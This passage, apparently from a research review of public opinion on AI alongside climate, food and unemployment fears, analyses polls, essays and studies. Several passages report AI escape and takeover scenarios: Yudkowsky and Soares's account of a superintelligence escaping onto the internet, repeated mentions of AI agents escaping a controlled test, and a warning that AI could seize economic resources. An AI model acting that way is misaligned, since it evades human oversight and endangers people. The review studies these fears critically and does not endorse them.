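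That result is weak evidence against such a cluster because the numbers were small. About 130 people, or 9% of the 1,452 respondents, named AI. If a tenth of respondents named food shortages, only about ten lists would include both by chance, and even a fairly strong connection would add just a handful. The limit of three answers may also create misleading patterns. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI, and Elsey and Moss suggest that this may be because they were much less likely to name climate change, which left room for another answer.

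In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens to rate their concern about each of nine possible causes of human extinction, so they could express concern about as many as they liked. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. The figures were 53 percent for a pandemic, 52 percent for climate change and 46 percent for AI. Fewer were concerned about an act of God, an asteroid, worldwide infertility or an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine causes, and 17 percent about none.

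Both of those last figures are far higher than they would be if the concerns were unrelated. Multiplying the nine percentages together gives fewer than one person in a thousand who would worry about everything, so people who worry about one cause of extinction tend to worry about others. Some of them may be anxious people, and some may have ticked the same box all the way down, which would help explain why so many reported worrying about both climate change and aliens. Either way, this is evidence that the same people fear several threats separately. YouGov didn't ask whether they expected the threats to coincide or to cause one another.

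### Believing that the end is near

In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), the psychologist Matthew Billet explains that some people take the end of the world to mean human extinction, while others picture the collapse or transformation of civilisation, or the physical destruction of the Earth. A compound catastrophe of hunger, unemployment and climate disruption would fit collapse much better than extinction.

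*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring these beliefs, developed through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. It covers five dimensions of belief: how close the end is, how far humans will cause it, how far God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will ultimately be good or bad. Human and divine causes are separate dimensions, so a person can believe in both. But the dimensions don't distinguish between someone who expects a single nuclear war to end humanity and someone who expects several human-made crises to end it together.

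The main study in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) was preregistered, meaning the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Of the 1,409 American adults in the study, 28.9 percent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. In YouGov's British polls, only about a tenth of people thought a human extinction event likely in their lifetime. The difference is probably due partly to nationality and partly to wording. "End of the world" is broader than "human extinction" and can include a religious event that believers expect to survive in some form.

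Billet and colleagues recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to compare them, so their sample is a poor basis for a precise national figure. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that evangelicals and Muslims were the most likely to expect a divine cause and to see the end as a good thing. Nonreligious participants felt the end was further away. Most people in every group agreed that humans would play a part.

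After answering the questionnaire, each participant read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random:

- economic, such as a debt crisis or the collapse of supply chains
- environmental, such as natural disasters or a failure to limit climate change
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war
- societal, such as a pandemic or the erosion of social cohesion
- technological, such as AI or disinformation

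Participants then rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, namely spending 10 percent of American GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, or overthrowing the government and social order.

People who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. *Apocalypse now?*, a news release from Billet's university, UC Irvine, presents this as a challenge to the older idea that such believers stop caring about the future. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risk, whereas those who expected a divine cause were less willing to support extreme measures. People who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk, yet supported more extreme action against it. The researchers found that neither religious fundamentalism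 nor a general tendency to believe conspiracy theories explained this combination.

Together, the beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16 percent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). Those figures are respectable for a survey of attitudes, though they leave most of the variation unexplained. They also don't show that the beliefs caused people's views of the risks, because the researchers assigned the risks at random but couldn't assign the beliefs. An unmeasured trait might lead people both to expect the end of the world and to see every danger as grave.

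The study's main weakness for understanding combined fear is that each participant judged only one kind of risk. The results suggest that people who expect the end soon would see AI, climate change and pandemics as more severe than other people do. But they can't show how many participants feared more than one of these risks or expected them to arrive together. The technological category also included disinformation, so its results aren't about AI alone.

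### The question that pollsters have not asked

No published survey appears to ask people about AI, food shortages, climate disruption and mass unemployment as a single event. In some polls, respondents have to choose between causes. In January 2022, YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults whether human extinction would more likely result from technology, such as AI or nuclear weapons, or from an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. Fifty-one percent chose the environment, 27 percent chose technology and 22 percent said "don't know". The question had no option for the two acting together, and a longer list of causes in the same poll had no item for food shortages, unemployment or several crises at once.

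A better survey would ask each person to estimate the chance of mass unemployment from AI by a given year, of a global food crisis by the same year, and of both. It would then ask whether the unemployment would make the food crisis more likely. The estimates would show whether people expect the crises to coincide, and the last question would show whether they think one would help cause the other. Without that question, a high estimate for both could mean that a person expects a third event, such as a war, to cause them.

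The pollster would also have to guard against the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging a combination of events more likely than one of the events in it. In YouGov's American poll of April 2023, 43 percent of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race when YouGov asked early on, before mentioning any cause. When it later named nuclear weapons as the cause, 66 percent were concerned, though that is only one form of extinction. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy. Strictly speaking, the fallacy is about probability, and people may reasonably find a specific danger more upsetting than an abstract one. But a vivid account of AI, hunger and a failing climate could raise the answers in the same way, so the pollster would need to ask one random group the combined question and another the separate questions.

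## How do commentators combine AI with climate, food and economic collapse?

Essayists and bloggers often write about combinations of crises that pollsters don't ask about. Some list AI among other threats. Others argue that it has overtaken climate change as the main danger, or that the powerful will use it to protect themselves while the climate fails. Fewer explain how one crisis would cause another, and those who do usually skip a step.

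### AI as one item on a list

In *Sleepwalking on Megathreat Mountain*, written around the World Economic Forum's January 2023 meeting in Davos, the economist Roubini lists AI among the "megathreats" to the world, along with debt, inflation, war, pandemics and climate change. He argues that AI and robotics threaten to bring more inequality, permanent unemployment and deadlier weapons, and that these problems, together with the other megathreats, turn people against democratic capitalism and strengthen extremists.

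Roubini's precedent is the period from 1914 to 1945, when a pandemic, a stock market crash and unemployment above 20 percent helped fascists and Nazis to power. That history supports his claim that mass unemployment can help extremists, but not his claim that AI will put people out of work permanently, for which he gives no evidence. Nearly four years after he wrote, American unemployment is about 4 percent. He could still be right, since AI systems are far more capable now than they were then.

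Heinberg is a senior fellow of the Post Carbon Institute, an environmental think tank. His essay *From Climate Crisis to Polycrisis*, in the magazine World Literature Today, lists eight risks, with AI seventh, and describes more causal links between them than Roubini's does. He argues that crises compete for money and officials' time, so each makes the others harder to manage. In his account, AI adds convincing fake news, which feeds denial and political polarisation, and these block action on climate change.

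The argument's weakest point is its assumption that better fakes will persuade more people. Climate denial was already widespread when fakes were crude, so many people may not need convincing fakes to believe what suits them. Heinberg also traces the parts of the polycrisis to one cause, society's dependence on fossil fuels. He shows how this dependence leads to warming, mining and toxic chemicals, but not how it leads to AI.

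Roubini and Heinberg each expect several crises at once and claim that some of them are causally linked, but most of the argument in both essays would be unchanged if AI were left out.

### AI ahead of climate change

Other texts put AI ahead of other threats, either in public attention or in potential danger. The Star's *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026) describes both dangers as frightening and caused by humans, and says AI has "raced to the forefront of the global conversation". Beeson's *From climate crisis to AI catastrophe* claims that superintelligent AI could be a greater threat than climate change or war.

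Beeson is a former professor of international politics who wrote the article around the COP30 climate conference in Brazil. He takes his account of AI from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that companies and governments are racing to build systems much smarter than people. In their account, such a system would almost certainly have different preferences from ours. It could escape onto the internet, pursue its own goals and destroy humanity along the way, without any particular wish to dominate us.

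Beeson admits that he isn't qualified to judge the technical argument about AI. He says much the same about climate science, where he trusts what most informed observers believe. He shows no such consensus on AI, and relies on Yudkowsky, Soares and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The claim that an AI's preferences would almost certainly conflict with ours therefore rests on their authority.

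He also says he is unsure what "escaping onto the internet" means. Such an escape is easier to picture now that OpenAI's agents have escaped a controlled test, but that doesn't show that an AI system would go on to kill everyone.

Beeson sees a common cause behind climate change and the dangers of AI, because in both cases some people profit from business as usual and governments fail to cooperate. He doesn't say that either would make the other worse. His remark that familiar threats "may not be quite as bad as we thought" is presumably ironic, since a greater danger elsewhere wouldn't make them less harmful.

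The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026), in *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won’t*, also gives AI priority, but because there is less time to deal with it, whatever the scale of the damage. He adds that decisions about AI in the next few years could shape how society handles every other problem, including climate change. This is a causal link, though a vague one, because AI could improve or worsen the response to climate change.

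Sceptics also say that AI is replacing climate change as the great public alarm. *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia, mocks a documentary about Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who warns of a superior alien intelligence, and calls him the Al Gore of AI. The columnist and Beeson would agree that this change is happening but disagree about whether either alarm is justified. Survey evidence for the change is mixed. Some fears of AI ranked above climate change in Chapman University's 2026 list, but AI came well below it in The Elders' survey.

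### The climate losses already under way

Prideaux (2026), who writes the newsletter Radically Local, objects to this way of ranking dangers in *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine*. Prideaux compares AI to a scarecrow that distracts people while a fire burns the field, and describes a neighbourhood gathering soon after deadly floods in Nepal. A few people were worrying about friends there who weren't answering the phone, while others crowded around a meme that put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at 10 percent.

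Prideaux traces the meme to misreporting of MIT's Delphi study, in which 272 experts judged that many categories of AI risk had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Prideaux is right that the study's threshold for catastrophe is far short of extinction. But the meme may instead come from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who has given a similar figure for an existential threat.

The essay is stronger on double standards. Economic losses attributable to climate change already run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so climate change would meet the study's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Prideaux complains that people hear "catastrophic" as apocalyptic when the subject is AI, but treat equal or greater harm from climate change as open to debate.

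Prideaux doesn't establish that fear of AI has reduced concern about the climate. The neighbours in the shed might have ignored Nepal even if nobody had brought a phone. It would take experiments to find out whether one fear displaces another.

In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, published in the British magazine Prospect, Mudd doubts that people are imagining an AI catastrophe at all. Mudd draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that humans could now produce far more than they could imagine, a problem he called the "Promethean gap". People can picture nuclear war as mushroom clouds and pandemics as hospitals, but "loss of control over superintelligence" brings no particular picture to mind. Prideaux's scene fits this rather well, because the people around the phone went on to tell stories about AI's existing grip on society, which is much easier to picture than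 extinction.

Beeson and Prideaux agree on more of the facts than their headlines suggest. Beeson accepts that the climate is changing faster than even some pessimists expected, and Prideaux accepts that AI carries some risk of extinction. They disagree about how to weigh a harm with a long record against a larger one that has never happened. Prideaux demands a record of harm, which human extinction can't have until it is too late. Beeson's approach could rank any scenario first if it were terrible enough.

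Whether climate change or AI has the higher expected death toll depends on the probability that AI kills everyone. Prideaux cites an estimate of 96,893 climate-attributable deaths from one cause in a single year, or nearly a million over a decade at the same rate. A 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills all 8.2 billion people in that decade amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. The two figures would be equal if the chance were about 1 in 8,500. This comparison is rough because nobody knows the right probability for AI, and the climate figure is too low, since it covers only one cause of death and the toll will probably grow.

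Even a reliable answer wouldn't settle where public attention should go, because it also matters what that attention would achieve. Beeson inadvertently helps Prideaux's case by saying that remedies exist for climate change but none is known for superintelligence, which could be a reason to put more effort into climate change.

### AI in the service of an elite

The unsigned blog Collapse of Industrial Civilization links AI to climate breakdown, hunger and job loss. In its account, climate breakdown comes first, raising food prices, damaging infrastructure and driving people from their homes. Those at the top then find it harder to keep order and make a profit, so they use AI to cut labour costs and watch for unrest, including food riots. The poor suffer most from the collapse, while the rich use AI to protect themselves.

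This chain would count as a polycrisis if its links held. The blogger, whose qualifications the post doesn't give, cites a good deal of research for some of the links. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that automation displaced about 17 percent of labour within American industries from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks restored about 19 percent. From 1987 to 2016, automation displaced 16 percent, but new tasks restored only 10 percent.

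The blog, though, forecasts far too few job losses for a collapse. It estimates that 12.8 million Americans work in occupations significantly exposed to generative AI and forecasts that 13 to 25 percent of those jobs will disappear over two decades. That is at most 3.2 million jobs, or about 2 percent of total employment. The forecast draws on studies of factory automation and may well be too low for current AI, but a higher one would need separate evidence.

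The link from surveillance to climate unrest is also weak. The blogger shows that governments and companies have tools for predictive policing and facial recognition, and then says they could use them against food riots and climate migrants. That is possible, but the post gives no example of it. The blogger does reject conspiracy theories about a planned collapse, and calls a collapse that elites consciously steer more of a thought experiment than a scenario with empirical support. The blogger describes the milder version, in which elites merely follow their incentives, as "entirely consistent with existing evidence", but that evidence is also consistent with many other futures, including some in which AI makes food cheaper.

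Not all writers who expect collapse reject AI. Bendell (2025), in *After the Alarm*, discusses AI alongside societal collapse, but doesn't think that bias, misinformation or threats to privacy are reasons to stop using chatbots. He prefers an installation of the Chinese system DeepSeek to Silicon Valley's main products.

In another version, AI itself hoards resources. SEJ's *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), a news item from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes a warning that AI could destroy society gradually by taking all the world's economic resources and "depriving us of food, housing or medicine". Few texts link AI to hunger so directly, and this scenario does not depend on drought or a failed harvest. The quotation does not explain how an AI system would gain control of farms and warehouses while governments, armies and hungry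 people could still resist.

### Strong AI in a world heading for 3°C

In *Rehearsing the Unprecedented*, the climate futurist Steffen (2026) gives AI and climate change equal weight. He describes a set of scenarios in which the world is heading for 3°C of warming while strong AI becomes deeply embedded in people's lives. He says the two could interact to produce "complex discontinuities", meaning breaks with the past that make experience a poor guide. He warns that moving to the country and growing food offers no escape, because everyone still depends on the same markets and political systems. He also suspects that winners and losers are already being sorted.

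The interaction is central to the idea, but Steffen's written summary doesn't explain how it would work. One possible mechanism is the physical effect of data centres on the climate. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the writer Naomi Klein says she can't see how the present rush to build huge, near-identical data centres could ever be sustainable. This only links AI to the climate in one direction. For the two to interact, warming would also have to change what AI does or how people use it, as it does in the collapse blogger's story.

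In his earlier podcast *Is AI digital coal?*, Steffen (2026) suggests that the AI crisis resembles the climate crisis, because in both cases the risks grew quickly out of sight, politicians denied them, and recognition came suddenly. The analogy is not evidence of a combined catastrophe, since two crises can resemble each other without either affecting the other. Steffen also notes that some people in AI have a commercial interest in describing worst cases, because this makes their expertise seem more valuable, whereas oil companies never boasted that their product would melt the ice caps. Steffen has a milder interest of the same sort, as he sells workshops and consultations on preparing for climate disruption, though this doesn't make him wrong.

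### An old expectation in a new form

The philosopher Torres (2026) argues in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for most of Western history, nearly everyone thought humanity was indestructible. The ancient Greek Xenophanes expected humans to vanish but also to return, and Christians expected the world to end but humanity to live on with God. Torres uses the term "existential mood" for what people in a given period assume about extinction: whether it is possible, how likely it is, how soon it could come and what might cause it.

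This changed in the nineteenth century. Lord Byron wrote *Darkness*, a poem imagining a world without people, in 1816, after the eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia had cooled the climate and ruined harvests in Europe and North America. One of the earliest modern depictions of extinction therefore came out of a real crisis of both climate and food. In the 1850s, physicists realised that the second law of thermodynamics would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. In 1903, Bertrand Russell wrote that all human achievement would be buried in the ruins of the universe.

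Russell described a doom that was certain but very distant, while this year's commentators describe one that is close but still preventable. Yudkowsky and Soares want AI research to stop, which would be pointless if extinction were as inevitable as the second law of thermodynamics. Torres's evidence for the earlier mood comes mostly from poets, scientists and philosophers, though, and Torres is careful to say that it pervaded intellectual culture, "if not society more generally".

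Expecting catastrophe may be a lasting habit of modern life. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* cites the literary scholar Paul Saint-Amour, who calls it the quintessential modern attitude. The article also describes a student who asked a guest speaker how to keep loved ones safe from armed Republicans once planetary catastrophe had driven everyone behind walls. The speaker suggested worrying more about growing vegetables than about buying guns. The long record of failed predictions is some reason for doubt, but a weak one in the case of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true.

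### What readers and forum users write

The writers above show which combined stories are in circulation, but not whether their readers believe them, and most of the evidence about lay people concerns simpler fears. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, called the technology's environmental impact "catastrophic" and asked why the newsletter's author opposed degrowth, a deliberate shrinking of the economy. The reader added that "climate collapse" might leave no choice. This comment does contain causal links, from AI to environmental damage and from a failing climate to a smaller economy.

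A commenter on the writer Caitlin Johnstone's site thought AI did too much harm to the environment and to human intelligence, but did not say that either harm makes the other worse. On the collapse blog, a reader praised the essays and complained that the evening news never offers such a broad analysis. People who comment have usually chosen a writer they like, so their agreement is little evidence of what anyone else thinks.

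Studies of online forums cover many more people. *AI as a threat?* (2025) analysed posts from 2009 to 2024 in 72 Reddit forums for occupations from actuaries to firefighters. Many users worried about losing their jobs, while professionals increasingly used AI in their own work and praised the time it saved. *Topics, Temporal Patterns, and Network Characteristics* tracked the subjects in Reddit discussions of AI. "Workplace replacement" was emerging, and "Civilization and AI" had faded and come back. Both studies show that the separate fears exist, but neither shows whether the people who worry about their jobs also expect civilisation to fall, or see job losses as the cause.

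Interviews give people more room to explain such a connection. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, a version of the company's model Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries about their hopes and concerns. Everyone in the sample had a Claude account, so it can't represent the public and leaves out anyone frightened enough to avoid AI.

### What journalists think their audiences understand

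Many journalists doubt that their audiences understand how crises connect. Mocatta, Saville and colleagues (2024), in *Are Journalists Reporting the ‘Global Polycrisis’?*, surveyed 744 journalists for the Earth Journalism Network between October 2023 and January 2024. Asked whether audiences in their country understood the concept of polycrisis, 29 percent said "not at all", 33 percent "slightly", 29 percent "somewhat", and 8 percent very well or extremely well.

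These are guesses about audiences by journalists who rarely use the idea themselves. Forty-seven percent had not used the term or a similar concept in the past year, and about a fifth had done so only once or twice. Journalists with longer careers were less likely to use it and more likely to think audiences didn't understand it. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and social media and kept only those who sometimes covered climate or the environment, so other journalists may be even less familiar with the idea.

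Some of the resistance was to the word "polycrisis" itself. In interviews with 74 journalists, several called it jargon, and one in Cambodia said that anyone who found it in their stories should ask them to leave the field. Most still thought it important to show how crises connect. Their audiences may understand more than the survey suggests, since people can see that a drought raises the price of bread without knowing the word.

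When the researchers asked which angles journalists would use for a story about the polycrisis, 88 percent chose environment and climate, 58 percent public health and 53 percent food systems. The nine options also included conflict, migration and the economy, but not AI or any other technology.

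## Do people expect AI unemployment to lead to social breakdown?

About one in five people in the United Kingdom expect AI to eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest. Civil unrest could mean a month of strikes and marches, which is far less than social breakdown. Still, polls on AI seldom measure this kind of belief, that one crisis will cause another. In the United States, about two-thirds of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most pollsters don't ask what people think those losses would lead to.

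### From job losses to unrest in Britain

The British figure comes from King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). In the second half of April, the polling firm Opinium surveyed a general sample of 2,000 people aged 16 and over, 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students, and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees. The researchers reported separately on the 1,215 people in the general sample who had jobs.

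In one question, respondents chose which of two statements was closer to their view: "AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, leading to widespread unemployment", or AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. A second question offered three statements: that AI will destroy jobs quickly enough to set off civil unrest, that it will destroy them too slowly for that, or that new jobs will appear in time for society to adjust without serious upheaval.

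| Group | Widespread unemployment | Job losses fast enough to cause unrest | Job losses, but not fast enough | New jobs in time | Don't know (unrest question) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 57% | 22% | 31% | 16% | 31% |
| Aged 16–29 | 56% | 28% | 34% | 18% | 20% |
| University students | 55% | 34% | 33% | 24% | 10% |
| Workers | 54% | 23% | 32% | 18% | 27% |
| Employers | 37% | 10% | 44% | 35% | 10% |

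On the unrest question, employers were about as likely as the general public to expect AI to eliminate jobs (54 percent against 53, adding the two kinds of job loss together). Among those who expected job losses, roughly two-fifths of the public also expected unrest, compared with fewer than a fifth of employers. Employers may have a better idea of how quickly a company can replace people, or they may be less exposed to the consequences.

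Students look much more fearful than the general public in good part because they are more willing to give an opinion. Among people who chose one of the three statements, 37 percent of students and 32 percent of the public expected unrest.

Most people who expect widespread unemployment don't seem to expect unrest. Even if everyone who chose the unrest statement also expected widespread unemployment, 35 percent of the public would still have expected unemployment without choosing unrest. That is about three-fifths of those who expected unemployment, though some of that 35 percent may have answered "don't know" on unrest.

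The wording also tied unrest to how quickly work disappears, so it offered no suitable answer to people who expect a slow decline in work to end in riots, or who expect unrest over who owns the machines. The question gave no date either.

King's College London also asked what would happen to the economy if AI did lead to widespread job losses. Half the public said it would be worse than a normal recession, 15 percent said it would be similar and 10 percent said it would be better, with the rest unsure. People could answer whether or not they expected the job losses, so the question measures what they think the losses would cause. But the "worse" option included a reason, that "AI would keep improving and taking more jobs before workers could recover", which may have led some respondents to choose it.

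Fifty-nine percent of the public also thought companies would spend their savings from AI on more AI, leading to further job losses, while 15 percent thought they would use the money to hire people in new roles. Sixty-five percent thought the economic benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies. Fifty-one percent agreed that AI would increase income inequality and polarise society, as did 55 percent of Americans in a January Ipsos survey.

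Together, these beliefs form a fairly complete account of how AI could damage a society: jobs disappear, the savings pay for more AI, the rich keep the proceeds, and people turn on one another. But the published results don't show how many people hold all of these beliefs. Someone who did would expect AI alone to start a chain of social and economic harms, which is different from expecting AI, a failed harvest and a climate disaster to strike together.

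### American expectations about jobs

Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024, while only 5 percent expect more jobs. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

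The polling firm Verasight asked about a shorter period in a May survey on many topics. Respondents said how far they agreed that AI would cause "widespread job losses" among American workers within ten years. Twenty-six percent strongly agreed, 42 percent agreed, 21 percent were neutral and 11 percent disagreed, according to *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026). Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them, so a question that offered both sides might have found less agreement.

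Nearly the same share of people expect "widespread job losses" within ten years as expect "fewer jobs" within 20, although the first is a much bolder forecast. Respondents are probably expressing a general view that AI is bad for jobs, rather than predicting what will happen by a particular date.

The answer options in a poll affect the share of optimists more than the share of pessimists. In February, 63 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs, 7 percent said it would increase the number and 12 percent expected no effect. The other 18 percent gave none of these answers. In May, CBS News (2026) published a similar question from a survey carried out by YouGov, in which every respondent gave one of the three answers. In that survey, 65 percent expected fewer jobs, 18 percent expected more and 17 percent expected no effect. If the two samples are comparable,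 most people who were unsure in February would have answered "more jobs" or "no effect" if they had been pressed to choose.

By September, after the news about escaped AI agents, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were optimistic about AI's contribution to science, concerned that it might take jobs, and in favour of slowing but not stopping its development. As far as these results show, people who worried about both jobs and rogue AI had two separate fears. Neither worry implies the other, since an AI system could take over much office work without disobeying instructions.

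Polls differ on whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of people under 30 who expect fewer jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent, while among people aged 65 and over it rose from 58 to 63 percent. The Quinnipiac University Poll also found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about jobs. But in CBS News (2026), younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. One possible reason is that Pew offered "not sure" as an answer. If older people choose it more often, they will look less pessimistic in Pew's results than in a poll without that option.

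People can also expect job losses without expecting the economy to fail. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults, who expected AI to bring economic growth but not jobs. In an April Fox News poll of voters (Balara, 2026), 56 percent said AI mostly hurts job creation in the United States, but only 42 percent said it hurts the national economy. People who expect growth without jobs might still fear unrest, perhaps more than people who expect everyone to get poorer, but the pollsters didn't ask them about it.

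### Their own jobs and everyone else's

People worry much less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Britain, 69 percent of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, but only 38 percent were worried that AI would replace them, and 16 percent were very worried. In the American poll that GovTech describes, 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities, while 30 percent feared that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier.

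Part of the gap can come from whom pollsters count and what period they ask about. In Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026), 23 percent of adults were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job to AI during 2026, but another 28 percent said they didn't work. Among those who did work, about 32 percent were concerned. The question also covered only one year, so a worker who expected to be safe until 2030 could truthfully say "not concerned at all".

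The gap could exist even if nobody were fooling themselves. If AI eliminated one job in five, everyone who predicted widespread job losses would be right, and four-fifths of workers could also be right in expecting to keep their jobs. Some people are presumably too confident about their own prospects, but pollsters can't tell in advance which ones.

Personal fear about AI and work doesn't follow the usual pattern of economic insecurity. King's College London found that 45 percent of British workers with higher education qualifications were worried about AI replacing them, compared with 34 percent of other workers. Half of parents with children under 30 were worried about what AI would do to their children's careers. Parents who are retired or have secure jobs can therefore still have a personal reason to fear AI's effect on work.

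It can be hard to tell whether people who fear losing jobs to AI also expect social breakdown. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured self-driving trucks running day and night along Interstate 35. The article doesn't include any views he may have on what would happen to towns full of unemployed drivers.

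The poll behind that article, published by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that about eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize protecting workers, and about as many want it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. People can want workers protected because they expect riots, because they know a truck driver whose job is at risk, or because it seems fair, so this result doesn't show how many expect social breakdown.

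### Job loss as a campaign message

Campaigners have tested whether fear of job loss can move people to act. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 18 short messages about AI to 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

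The researchers used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. They did this 15 times with different sets, so they saw each of the 18 messages about 3.3 times on average. The results rank the messages against each other but don't show how compelling respondents found each one on its own.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which performed more consistently. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Those about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

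Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. A parent can imagine a child coming to harm through a chatbot, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. They also suggest that high living costs made the threat to jobs feel more immediate. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test any of them, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the psychological ones comes from other subjects. Many respondents may simply have found extinction unlikely.

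Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation of AI. They hope that rules prompted by everyday harms, such as safety tests before a product's release, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They take existential risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see it come last. But the result supports the strategy their paper recommends, and they chose the messages. One unpopular message about AI therapy pulled down the average for mental health, and a better message about extinction might have raised the average for existential risk.

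The message most likely to get someone to sign a campaigner's petition may not describe what that person fears most. People might think a politician can save their job but can't do much about a superintelligence. The scores are also relative, so the paper goes too far when it calls existential risk "ineffective". Even the least compelling of the 18 messages could persuade many people who saw it alone. The message testing also took place months before AI agents made front-page news by escaping a controlled test.

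None of the six themes combined crises, so the experiment can't show whether "AI will take your job" becomes more or less persuasive when the message also warns of riots or hunger. Trippenbach and colleagues do argue that the public sees AI as one part of a wider set of pressures that make life harder and less stable, which would be a kind of combined fear. Their evidence is that better-off people are more optimistic about AI and also trust institutions more. This fits their theory, but it equally fits the simpler idea that richer people expect to make money from AI.

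Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk of unemployment to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. This is some evidence against predictions of unrest, because workers who lose their jobs to AI and blame themselves seem less likely to riot than workers who blame the government or their employer. However, a few people's attitudes before such job losses are a poor guide to what millions would do afterward.

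### What has happened to jobs so far

People expect much larger job losses than have happened so far. American unemployment was still about 4 percent in October 2026.

Official statistics show some weakness in the jobs most exposed to AI. Parker reports in *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* that combined employment in 18 such occupations tracked by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. This gap of one percentage point is small, and AI may not be responsible for all of it.

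The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. In testimony to a US Senate committee, the economist Palagashvili described two studies that found weaker entry into occupations highly exposed to AI among workers aged 22 to 25. Neither study found a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers. Palagashvili also points out that hiring in many of these occupations began to fall before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started the decline.

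Surveys of employers suggest that AI is reducing jobs at a minority of firms. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) found that the share of private-sector firms worldwide reporting job losses from AI over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share reporting gains. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that 22 percent of British employers had made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI, rising to 29 percent of large organisations. JUST Capital, an American non-profit that studies corporate behaviour, found that 19 percent of corporate leaders reported significant job cuts so far. These figures count firms, not jobs, so a company that left one vacancy unfilled could count as much as one that closed a department.

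Workers blame AI less often. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025) found that, of 139 Americans who had lost a job in the previous year, 13 percent thought AI had replaced them or reduced the need for their role, while 73 percent said it had nothing to do with it. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error is ten points. The question also leaves out people who were never hired, the group in which research on young workers finds the harm.

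McNerney (2026), in *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen*, cites gloomier figures. The United States added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, and lost 92,000 in February 2026. McNerney, a California state senator, accepts that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates. It is hard to measure the effect of AI in an economy with all of these problems, because jobs would probably have been scarce anyway.

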